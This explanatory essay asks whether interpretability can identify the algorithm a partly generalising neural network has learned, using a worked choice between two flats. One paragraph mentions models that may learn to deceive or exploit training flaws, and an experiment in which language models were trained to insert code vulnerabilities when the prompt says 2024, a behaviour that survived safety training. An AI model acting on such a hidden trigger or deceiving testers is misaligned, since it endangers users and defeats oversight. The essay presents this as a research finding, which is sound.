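# Can interpretability confirm which algorithm a neural network has learned when it generalises only partly?

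## The question, with a small example

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, and training adjusts them automatically until the network's answers match a set of examples. People write the training procedure but not the method the finished network uses to reach an answer, and usually nobody knows what that method is. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the method from the network's internal numbers.

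It is hardest to confirm which algorithm a network has learned when the network generalises only partly. Such a network gives right answers on some kinds of input that were not in its training examples and wrong answers on others. It may have learned the general rule behind the examples but apply it with some defect, or it may have learned a collection of special cases that happen to give the rule's answer on most inputs. The two possibilities can produce similar outputs, and it is an open question how far examining the network's internals can tell them apart.

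### Inside a transformer

Most language models in use today, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer takes in a row of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one, called its embedding. Each layer of the network then adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, and describes it as a channel that carries results from one layer to later ones without doing any processing itself.

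A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It scores pairs of positions by the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the head then adds to each position a blend of the values from the positions it has scored, mixed in those shares. The layer's other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer used one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a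 rescaling step, one layer does this to the stream h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

The matrices hold the network's parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes for a particular input. Anyone who has the model's files can read all the parameters and activations exactly, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Elhage and colleagues compare working this out to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

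Some researchers start from neurons, which are the entries of the MLP's inner vector. One neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so others look for features, which are directions or other shapes in the space of activations that correspond to a concept and affect the output when someone changes them. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

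### Training selects outputs

Each training step runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs by different methods.

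Training makes some algorithms more likely than others. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) accepts that many kinds of network could in principle solve a task "via every algorithm imaginable", but points out that trained networks do not end up with just any solution; their internal activity often matches recordings from brains. In one simple linear network, a penalty on large parameters was enough to leave a single internal configuration for a given function. These tendencies give some reason to expect one algorithm over another, but they only support a guess about any particular network.

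The guess can be badly wrong. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, challenged people to find the function that labelled a small transformer's training data and the mechanism by which the trained network works. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* explains how the network assigns its labels but does not identify the original labelling function. It argues that nobody could find that function by studying the network, because the network had not learned it.

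### A function and the ways to compute it

A mathematical function specifies which output goes with each input. An algorithm is a series of steps for getting from the input to the output. For example, one can multiply 17 by 6 by adding six 17s or by adding 60 and 42, which are different algorithms for the same function. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction for graphs of elementary operations, where more than one graph can compute a single function.

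Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that two algorithms are the same. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks agreement on a finite set of inputs as the weakest form of equivalence, since infinitely many algorithms, always including a lookup table, agree with any given one on such a set.

The basic reason to look inside a network is that different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks, one with four noisy units that feed back into each other and one in which signals only run forward along a chain. At a fixed delay after the input, the two give every output with exactly the same probability, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. But a standard measure of how far a system's parts work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for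 the first network and zero for the second. Recording one interior unit a step earlier can distinguish the networks, because the probabilities differ there.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that an algorithm, in the useful sense, is a description much shorter than the full list of a network's operations. "Multiply each difference by its weight and add" is such a description. This answers the objection that the parameter matrices are already the algorithm because they specify every multiplication and addition. The same work also argues that an arbitrary setting of a large network's parameters should not be expected to have any short description. So when somebody asks whether a network computes a weighted sum or follows a set of if-statements, the answer may be that it does neither in any tidy sense.

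### Three rules for one choice

Take a choice between two flats, A and B, which differ in size and in quiet. A buyer gives size a weight w1 and quiet a weight w2. Both are whole numbers from 1 to 5, and they are never equal. The difference d1 is A's score for size minus B's, and d2 is the same for quiet; each is −2, −1, 1 or 2. A transformer receives the four numbers as tokens and must answer A or B. (The buyer's weights are part of the input. They have nothing to do with the network's parameters, which people unhelpfully also call weights.)

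The weighted-sum rule multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the products. It gives A if the total, w1·d1 + w2·d2, is positive and B if it is negative. This total is the dot product of w and d.

The branching rule consists of if-statements and never multiplies or adds anything. If w1 is larger than w2, it uses only d1; if w2 is larger, it uses only d2. It outputs A if the difference it uses is positive and B if it is negative. A transformer can implement either rule, at least approximately.

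The two rules agree on 296 of the 312 inputs that have a right answer, or 94.9%. There are 20 possible pairs of unequal weights and 16 pairs of differences, which give 320 inputs. The other 8 have no right answer because their weighted sum is zero, as with w = (2,1) and d = (1,−2).

The remaining 16 inputs are the disagreement set, meaning the inputs on which two candidate algorithms give different answers. In each of them, the two attributes favour opposite options, the differences have size 1 for the heavier attribute and 2 for the lighter one, and the heavier weight is less than twice the lighter. Only four pairs of weights qualify: 3 and 2, 4 and 3, 5 and 3, and 5 and 4. Each pair can come in either order and with either pattern of signs, which makes 16. For example, with w = (3,2) and d = (1,−2), the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so the weighted-sum rule gives B. The branching rule depends only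 on the attribute with the larger weight, so it gives A.

If the network were trained on all 312 inputs, those 16 answers would count as errors and training would keep adjusting the parameters. The network could eliminate the errors by learning to multiply or by adding an exception to the branching rule. The patched branching rule follows the lighter attribute if that attribute's difference is opposite in sign to the heavier attribute's and exactly twice as large, and the heavier weight is less than twice the lighter. Otherwise, it follows the heavier attribute as before.

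| Weights w | Differences d | w1·d1 + w2·d2 | Weighted-sum rule | Branching rule | Patched branching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1) | (1,−2) | 2 | A | A | A |
| (3,2) | (1,−2) | −1 | B | A | B |
| (7,5) | (1,−2) | −3 | B | A | B |
| (5,2) | (1,−3) | −1 | B | A | A |

The patched rule matches the weighted sum on all 312 inputs, so it makes no errors on the training examples. It also gets the row with weights 7 and 5 right, although those weights never occur in training. When every difference is 1 or 2 in size, the lighter attribute can outweigh the heavier one only if the lighter one's difference is 2 and the heavier one's is 1. It then does so exactly when the heavier weight is less than twice the lighter, which is the condition the patch checks. Testing new weights, however large, would therefore never expose an error as long as the differences stay 1 or 2 in size.

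The patched rule gets some inputs with new differences wrong. With w = (5,2) and d = (1,−3), the sum is 5 − 6 = −1, so the right answer is B. The patch does not apply, because 3 is not twice 1, and the rule gives A. If the weights stay between 1 and 5 and differences of size 3 are allowed, there are 400 new inputs that contain at least one such difference. Eight of these are ties. The patched rule gets 36 of the other 392 wrong, a score of 90.8%.

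This is partial generalisation, which means answering correctly on some kinds of input absent from training and incorrectly on others. Inputs drawn in the same way as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it systematically are out-of-distribution. Both the new weights and the new differences are out-of-distribution here. The patched rule works completely for one change and only partly for the other, so whether it generalises has no single answer.

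Suppose a trained transformer answers A on the last row of the table. It might be running on if-statements, but a network that multiplies and adds could make the same mistake. The digit 3 appeared in training only as a weight, never as a difference, so such a network might treat a difference of −3 as −2. It would then compute 5 − 4 = 1 and answer A. The wrong answer alone therefore can't establish whether the algorithm is unsound or a sound algorithm received a faulty input.

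### The same rules in people and in language models

Researchers have studied both of the example's main rules in people for decades. *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* lists them among the standard strategies of choice. The weighted additive strategy multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and sums the results. The lexicographic strategy picks whichever option is better on the most important attribute, and moves to the next attribute only if the options tie.

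Two studies differ on which strategy most people use. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, asked respondents to choose between pairs of immigrants, Senate candidates and climate policies, and fitted a statistical model to each person's choices. Where the two options always differed on every attribute, the model classified 53.7% of respondents as following their most important attribute and 29.8% as weighing all the attributes. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* reports that most participants weighed all the attributes. It used only the trials on which the two strategies conflict, and classified participants as weighers if more than half of their choices on those trials fitted weighing. About 69% were classified as weighers with three or four attributes, and 63% with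 five.

The tasks differ, so the two results need not conflict. In both, a label such as "weigher" means only that weighing fits the choices better than the other strategies on the list. Someone who used a patched rule would probably be labelled a weigher.

Work on language models has the same limitation, in a setting close to the two flats. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options (condos for Macbeth, refrigerators for Thor) according to five random hidden weights between −100 and 100. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. Then they collected 50 new choices per character from each model and estimated the weights behind them by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts a series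 of yes-or-no outcomes. The estimates correlated with the hidden weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The models had clearly picked up what the characters care about. It is less clear whether they compute a weighted sum, because logistic regression assumes one and does not test for it. It would still return a set of weights for choices made by if-statements. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the study has a related limit, because its set-up probes stable traits of a model and not the computation in any single run.

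Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the task on Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable parameters. For one experiment they kept only models whose estimated weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.9 or more, partly because this "ensures that the models' true decision process is close to linear". That claim is too strong, because the filter does very little to rule out a longer list of conditions that tracks the weighted sum closely. It is decent evidence against the plain branching rule, since nearly all of the estimated weight would fall on one attribute if a model followed only that attribute, and this would usually lower the correlation.

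Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, are more careful about what a good fit shows. They had models from four families choose between options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, so the difference on each attribute ranged from −2 to 2. A fitted weighted sum predicted 80.4% of the choices on problems not used in the fitting. They call this sum an operational reconstruction and deny that it gives direct access to the truth about how the models decide. In the two-flats example, a rule that never adds anything agrees with a weighted sum 94.9% of the time, which supports their caution.

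### Why the answer matters

The algorithm determines what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tested, and for a widely used model those are nearly all of its inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Safety researchers ask the question about goals and values. A model that behaves honestly in every test may have learned something like a general rule of honesty, or it may have learned a set of conditions that produce honest answers on the tested inputs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that it may be hard to tell whether very capable systems act as they do because they are aligned with human aims or because they have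 learned to deceive or to exploit flaws in training. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which a team deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Predicting behaviour on untested inputs is what one would most want from interpretability, but Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe that the field "rarely predicts how a model will respond to unseen input data".

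## How a transformer can compute a weighted sum or a set of branches

To predict a network's answers on untested inputs, we first need to know what mechanisms it could contain. A neural network can easily compute a weighted sum if the weights never change, because a single row of a parameter matrix can hold them. A model that has learned the tastes of one fictional character could store them this way. The choice between two flats is harder because the buyer's weights are part of the input, so the network has to multiply one input by another, which only some parts of a transformer can do exactly.

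### Multiplication in attention

An attention head multiplies inputs twice. The first product is the score. If x_i and x_j are the vectors at positions i and j, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, then

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Elhage and colleagues describe the attention score as a bilinear form, so doubling either vector doubles the score. The head does not write this score into the residual stream. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head then computes a second product by multiplying each weight by a value vector.

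Two layers of attention are enough to build the weighted-sum rule with no MLP at all. The embedding is a lookup table, so it can store the logarithm of each weight. In the first layer, heads copy log w1 to the position of d1 and log w2 to the position of d2. In the second layer, a head at the last position gives those two positions the scores log w1 and log w2, and gives every other position a very low score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the shares are w1/(w1 + w2) and w2/(w1 + w2). With d1 and d2 as the values, the head outputs

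(w1·d1 + w2·d2) / (w1 + w2)

The denominator is positive, so the output has the same sign as the weighted sum. For w = (3,2) and d = (1,−2), the output is −1/5, so the answer is B.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use logarithms in a similar way. Their programming language, D-RASP, copies the steps of a transformer. They prove that one version of D-RASP computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a language whose programs produce counts and yes-or-no values. This version uses rounded numbers, has no access to positions, and allows only minus infinity and logarithms of positive fractions as parameters.

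By enlarging W_Q, training can multiply both scores by a number β. The shares then become proportional to w1^β and w2^β. At β = 1 the head gets all 312 inputs right. At β = 2 it gets 8 of the 16 inputs in the disagreement set wrong, namely those with weights 3 and 2 or 5 and 3. Once β passes about 3.11, it gives the branching rule's answer on all 16, because even the closest weights, 5 and 4, have a ratio of more than 2 to 1 when raised to the power β. The wiring stays the same as β grows. The head's answers move from one rule's to the other's, but there is no value of β at which it stops adding and starts branching.

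### Multiplication in the MLP

The classic MLP uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. ReLU consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a network of such units computes a function made of flat pieces. A product curves, so the network can only approximate it. One way is to use squares:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

The network then only has to approximate x². It can do this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into eight equal segments and joining the points on the curve at the ends of each segment with a straight line. On a segment that starts at p and has length h, the line is above the curve by (x − p)(p + h − x). This error is largest in the middle of the segment, where it equals h²/4, or 1/256 for h = 1/8. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) gives the maximum error for 2^m segments as 2^(−2m−2), and *Optimal approximation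 of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses the same bound.

The approximation is poor outside the range. No further unit switches on beyond x = 1, so the output keeps rising at the last segment's slope of 15/8. At x = 2 the output is 1 + 1.875 = 2.875, while the true square is 4.

Another network can match this one everywhere between 0 and 1 but give a different wrong value at 2. Yarotsky builds the eight segments from a "tooth" function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The network repeatedly applies the tooth to its own output, doubling the number of segments each time. The ReLU version of the tooth stays at zero beyond x = 1, so the network gives 2 at x = 2.

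The same eight segments are enough for the two flats if they are stretched. The weights run from 1 to 5 and the differences from −2 to 2, so w + d and w − d lie between −1 and 7. Eight segments of length 1 cover that range and meet the curve at every whole number, so every square is exact for the training inputs. Each square needs seven ReLU units plus a straight-line term that the residual stream can carry. Two products need four squares, or 28 units, and the network gets all 312 inputs right.

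The network computes two products, adds them and acts on the total, so its mechanism is a genuine weighted sum. It still fails outside its training range, because the last segment of the approximate square continues past 7 with a slope of 13. When w is large enough that w + d and w − d both exceed 7, the two approximate squares differ by 26d and the computed product is 6.5d, however large w is. For example, with w = (12, 5) and d = (1, −2), the true total is 12 − 10 = 2, so the right answer is A. If the embedding puts 12 in its proper place on the number line, the network gets 6.5 − 10 = −3.5 and answers B.

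Trained networks behave much like these hand-built ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. With ReLU units, the output continued in a straight line beyond the training range. With sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the outputs of ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear just outside the training data. Their proof covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, but their experiments showed the same behaviour at various depths and widths. The networks extrapolated well when the target was linear and the training data covered every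 direction from the origin.

Networks with smooth units can approximate a product more closely with fewer neurons. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) shows that four neurons can approximate multiplication to any desired accuracy, and Ayena (2025), in *Approximation with SiLU Networks*, works this out for SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU. The guarantee still covers only inputs below a bound chosen in advance.

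Many current language models avoid the problem with a different kind of MLP. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed layers that take two linear functions of the input, put one of them through a nonlinear function and multiply the results. In the version that Llama and OLMo use, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, a neuron computes Swish(gate) × input, where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, calls such gated layers the norm in today's language models. Since Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z, two of these neurons multiply exactly:

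Swish(w)·d + Swish(−w)·(−d) = w·d

This holds for numbers of any size. Many transformers rescale the vector before it enters the MLP, but rescaling multiplies both products by the same positive factor, so the sign of their sum doesn't change.

A model that can multiply exactly may still not learn to do so. Xu and colleagues gave some networks units that square their input and trained them on a quadratic function. The two-layer networks extrapolated well, but the four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers that the target does not contain.

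### How to build a branch

A branch needs a test and a way to act on the result. Two ReLU units can test which weight is larger:

t = ReLU(w1 − w2) − ReLU(w1 − w2 − 1)

The weights are unequal whole numbers, so t is 1 if w1 is larger and 0 if w2 is larger. A sigmoid unit approximates this when its input is far from zero, because its output is then close to 0 or 1.

In a later layer, two more units can let d1 through or block it:

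g1 = ReLU(d1 − 2(1 − t)) − ReLU(−d1 − 2(1 − t))

If t = 1, g1 equals d1. If t = 0, g1 is zero, because d1 is at most 2 in absolute value and so both units receive zero or a negative number. A second gate does the same for d2 with t and 1 − t exchanged, and the sum of the two gates is the difference on the heavier attribute. *Exact ReLU realization of tensor-product refinement iterates* (2026) uses a similar device and states that it is for gating, not general multiplication.

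For the patched rule, the network needs further thresholds for the exception and a unit that fires only when all the exception's conditions hold. Attention can also branch, as the head with a large β did. When one position's score is 10 higher than the only competing score, softmax gives that position an attention weight of 0.99995, so the head in effect copies its value.

Branches built this way also go wrong outside the training range. With w = (5,2) and d = (1,−3), the gate should block d2, but −3 is too large in magnitude to block fully, and −1 gets through. The total is 1 − 1 = 0, so the circuit gives no answer, although the branching rule from the first section gives A. A researcher who expects a branching network to make exactly the same errors as the written rule could therefore fail to recognise one.

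The gate also shows that branching and multiplying overlap. Within its working range, g1 equals t·d1, so choosing between two numbers is the same as multiplying one by 1 and the other by 0.

### A ReLU network is also a decision tree

The overlap goes further for networks made of ReLU units. On any given input, each unit is either on, and passes its input along, or off, and outputs zero. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear function. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to rewrite such a network as a decision tree with identical outputs. The tree checks whether each unit in turn is on, then applies the linear function for that pattern at the end of the path.

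Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5, using a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The equivalent decision tree has 16 leaves, of which 5 remain after deleting the paths that no input can take. The leaf for x above 1 computes 3.47x − 2.83. This gives 4.11 at x = 2, close to the correct value of 4, but 14.52 at x = 5, where the correct value is 25.

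Larger networks have enormous trees. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues prove in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a network with N ReLU units can have up to 2^N regions, each with its own linear rule, though the layout of the layers usually keeps the number well below that. The 28-unit network for the two flats uses eight straight pieces for each of its four squares, so its tree has 8⁴ = 4,096 leaves. Each leaf multiplies the four inputs by fixed coefficients and adds the results, so no leaf multiplies a weight by a difference.

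The equivalence proves that some finite set of if-statements has exactly the same outputs as the network on every input. This holds for every ReLU network, including the one that squares, subtracts and adds, so it is not evidence that a particular network branches. It also does not show that the network stores its cases separately, or that training found them one at a time.

The conversion to a decision tree also does not extend neatly to a whole transformer. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) gives an exact conversion for piecewise linear activation functions and only an approximate one for others. Aytekin covers smooth activation functions by allowing a tree with infinitely many branches, but concedes that this might not be useful. Attention and gated neurons multiply inputs together, so their outputs are curved functions that no finite tree with linear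 leaves can reproduce exactly.

### Criteria that keep the distinction useful

If every ReLU network can be written as if-statements, we have to ask which description better explains how the network works. One guide is length. The 28-unit network can be described in one line as a weighted sum but needs 4,096 leaves as a tree, so the sum is plainly better. Montúfar and colleagues trace such gaps to layers that map different inputs to the same internal value, as the absolute value does with 3 and −3. The network performs each later step once for all of these inputs, while the tree repeats it for each case. A fair measure of length should allow for this kind of sharing, because Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves if the branches share parameters.

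Length is less helpful for comparing the three rules for the two flats. The plain branching rule is about as short as the weighted sum, and the patched rule is only a sentence or two longer. The difference grows with a third attribute. The weighted sum gains one more product, but a branching rule needs new exceptions because two attributes with smaller weights can now together outweigh one with a larger weight, as with w = (4,3,2) and d = (1,−1,−1). Length also depends on the language used to describe the rules, and the weighted sum is long in a language with no multiplication. Huang and colleagues choose a language whose basic steps are those of a transformer, which seems the most sensible option, though others are possible.

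The two kinds of network also differ in which internal quantity they reuse across cases. The 28-unit network decides every case by the total, which is 2 for w = (4,1) and d = (1,−2), and −1 if the weights change to (3,2). A branching network reuses t, which records only which weight is larger. One can therefore look for a graded total or a yes-or-no value. Finding the total would be only partial evidence that the network decides by a weighted sum, because a network can compute a number without using it.

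Changing an internal value and watching the answer deals with that problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a system implements an algorithm when interventions on the system have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Take two inputs to which all three rules answer A:

- w = (5,2), d = (1,−2), with a total of 5 − 4 = 1
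- w = (5,4), d = (2,−2), with a total of 10 − 8 = 2

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the first input but replaces the second attribute's internal contribution with the one from the second input. In a weighted-sum network, −8 replaces −4, the total becomes −3 and the answer changes to B. In a network that uses either branching rule, the answer stays A, because the second attribute is the lighter one in both inputs and contributes nothing to the choice. This swap distinguishes the weighted sum from the patched rule, although the two agree on all 312 inputs. It works only if the researcher knows where the network represents each attribute's contribution, and Geiger and colleagues point out that one can divide the same system into variables in more than one way.

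The remaining criterion is the pattern of errors on new inputs. Rocha and colleagues hold that a model generalises outside its training data only if its internal representation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, and they count a piecewise-linear approximation of a curved function as a failure. That standard seems right for a network that must output an exact number, but it is too strict for one that makes a choice, because the choice depends only on the sign of the total.

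The 28-unit network shows why. Allow differences of size 3, as in the first section. No product is then off by more than 0.5, the true total is at least 1 in size unless there is a tie, and the network gets all 392 untied inputs right. The patched rule gets 36 of them wrong. With large weights it is the other way round:

| Weights w | Differences d | True total and answer | 28-unit ReLU network | Patched branching rule |
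|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | (1,−3) | −1, B | −1, B | A |
| (7,5) | (1,−2) | −3, B | −3.5, B | B |
| (12,5) | (1,−2) | 2, A | −3.5, B | A |

A tester who tried only larger weights would wrongly conclude that the patched rule had learned to weigh and that the network that multiplies had not. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to work out where each candidate mechanism should start to fail. The 28-unit network goes wrong when the sum of a weight and a difference gets well beyond 7, regardless of how the two attributes compare. The patched rule goes wrong when it has no exception for the ratio between the differences, even if all the numbers are small.

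### When a network does both

Each network so far has had a single mechanism, but a transformer can combine several. Elhage and colleagues show that attention heads work independently and add their outputs to the same residual stream. In the simplest transformers, the final scores are a sum of contributions, one for each path through the network. A general mechanism and a few memorised cases can therefore both add to the score of the same answer.

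Suppose the attention head from earlier has settled at β = 2. It then weighs both attributes by the squares of the buyer's weights and gets 8 of the 312 inputs wrong. On those inputs its output leans the wrong way only slightly, by 1/13 for weights 3 and 2, and by 7/34 for weights 5 and 3. A few MLP neurons that detect these eight inputs and shift the output by 0.3 in the opposite direction would correct all of them, giving the network perfect training accuracy.

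It would generalise partly to new inputs, for reasons that neither "weighted sum" nor "branches" describes well. Suppose the embedding supplies a suitable logarithm for 7, and d = (1,−2). With w = (7,5), the head compares 49 with 50 and correctly answers B. With w = (7,4), it compares 49 with 32 and answers A. The true total is 7 − 8 = −1, so the correct answer is B, but the memorised corrections do not cover that pair of weights.

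For a network like this, it makes more sense to ask how much each part contributes and on which inputs it determines the answer. The head alone determines the answer on 304 of the 312 training inputs, and the corrections determine it on the other 8. If a researcher removed the correcting neurons and tested 50 random training inputs, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the sample included none of those 8, in which case the neurons would appear to do nothing.

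## What tests on new inputs can settle

The easiest way to choose between two candidate algorithms is to run the network on inputs where they give different answers. This doesn't require looking inside the network. The tester specifies each candidate precisely enough to compute its answers, finds the inputs where the two differ, and checks which candidate's answers the network gives on those inputs.

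### Choosing inputs instead of sampling them

In the choice between two flats, the weighted-sum rule and the plain branching rule disagree on 16 of the 312 training inputs. If the network follows one of these rules exactly, testing it on a single input where they disagree shows which one. For example, with w = (3,2) and d = (1,−2), the weighted-sum rule gives B and the branching rule gives A.

Random inputs are much less efficient. If a share q of all inputs belongs to the disagreement set, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is

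(1 − q)^n

Here q is 16/312, or about 5.1%, so 50 random inputs miss all 16 disagreements about 7% of the time. Bringing that chance below 1% takes 88 inputs. If the candidates disagreed on only one input in 10,000, 50 random inputs would miss them all 99.5% of the time.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. It describes two-layer transformers that learned to tell which nodes of a random 20-node graph are connected. They were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their score fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate, fully linked clusters. The paper attributes this to heuristics that fit the random graphs too closely, which is probably right. But the score exaggerates the failure. A graph counts as correct only if the network gets all 400 ordered pairs of nodes right,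 so one wrong pair per graph would be enough for a score of zero.

### When the labels or the model contain errors

Random testing gets worse when some of the test labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong, a perfect weighted-sum network will disagree with the labels 2.5 times on average in a sample of 50, and a perfect branching network 4.8 times. Three or four mismatches would be unsurprising for either. Testing in the disagreement set avoids this problem because the tester compares the network's answers with the candidates' predictions instead of labels.

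A model's rule is harder to identify when the model makes mistakes. A network that weighs both attributes but errs on 5% of inputs has the same accuracy, to within a fraction of a percentage point, as one that follows the branching rule perfectly. If the errors were random, a few chosen inputs would still be enough to tell the two rules apart. The majority answer on three of them would point to the wrong rule less than 1% of the time.

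But a network's errors are rarely random. The 16 disagreements are all close calls, with totals between 1 and 3 in size, while totals elsewhere go up to 18. A network that computes the total slightly wrong will make its errors on close calls, so a weigher with 95% accuracy could get 15 of the 16 wrong. The attention head from the previous section that squares the buyer's weights is 97.4% accurate over all 312 inputs but gets half of the 16 disagreements wrong.

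It is therefore better to test all 16 inputs and look at the pattern. That head fails only on the eight inputs whose total has magnitude 1, which suggests that it uses some graded quantity. But an incomplete list of exceptions could fail on the same eight.

### Three explanations for one wrong answer

The weighted sum and the patched branching rule have no disagreements among the training inputs, so a tester has to try new kinds of input. A wrong answer there has more possible causes. Suppose the network answers A for w = (5,2) and d = (1,−3), where the right answer is B. At least three mechanisms would do this:

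- The patched branching rule has no exception for a difference three times as large as the other.
- A weighted-sum network reads the unfamiliar −3 as −2, as in the first section.
- The mixture from the previous section, which squares the weights and corrects eight memorised cases, computes 25 − 12 = 13.

Two more inputs separate them, if the embedding handles a weight of 7 properly:

| Weights w | Differences d | Right answer | Patched branching rule | Weighted sum that reads 3 as 2 | Mixture |
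|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | (1,−3) | B | A | A | A |
| (3,2) | (1,−3) | B | A | B | B |
| (7,4) | (1,−2) | B | B | B | A |

This works because each test introduces only one new thing. The second row has a new difference with familiar weights, and the third has a new weight with familiar differences. If an input had both, such as w = (7,4) and d = (1,−3), we couldn't tell which one caused a mistake.

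Another useful test is whether errors depend on the size of the true total or the category of the input. Of the 392 untied inputs with a difference of size 3, the patched rule gets 36 wrong. The misreading weigher gets 12 wrong and computes a total of zero on another 8, and the mixture gets those same 20 wrong. The true total has size 1 or 2 in all 20. The patched rule also fails when the total is far from zero. With w = (5,4) and d = (1,−3), the total is −7, but the rule gives A because it has no exception for that category of input.

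A patched rule could also misread 3 as 2. It would then give the same answers as the misreading weigher wherever the misread total isn't zero, because the two rules agree on all the familiar differences. Tests with a difference of 3 couldn't tell the two rules apart on those inputs until somebody repaired the encoding.

One can freeze every parameter except the embeddings for differences of 3 and −3, train those embeddings on some of the new inputs, and test the network on the rest. A network that computes a weighted sum would get all 392 answers right if it treated 3 as any number between 2.67 and 3.33. A network that uses the patched rule would do best by treating 3 as 2, and would still make 20 errors. Success on the held-out inputs would therefore be good evidence for the weighted sum, though an embedding has many entries and training might use them to carry an extra signal, such as "favour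 this attribute". Failure would be harder to interpret, because a later layer might cut off large values even when the embedding is right.

Researchers use similar controls in larger problems. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests models that plan routes on grid maps, where larger maps usually also mean longer distances. It separates the two by placing all the training maps inside 10 × 10 maps, which keeps the map size fixed without changing the correct route. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) varies the training data. Its networks estimate distances in a graph, and some may have too few layers to carry information far enough. It compares the same networks trained on distances up to 5 and up to 8. With the shorter range, the errors of two of the three networks grew to about 3 steps at distance 8, which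 the paper attributes to the missing distances and not to a lack of layers.

### Failure outside the training range

A collapse on longer inputs looks like strong evidence that a network never learned the general rule. *Attend or Perish* (2025) reports examples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta language model fine-tuned on six tasks with step-by-step solutions. Its accuracy at adding two numbers was 96.87% when they had up to four digits and 1.61% when they had five to ten. At translating symbols with a given table, its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. But when it had to track one-bit memory registers, the model still got 99.2% right on lists of up to 100 commands, after training on lists of 10.

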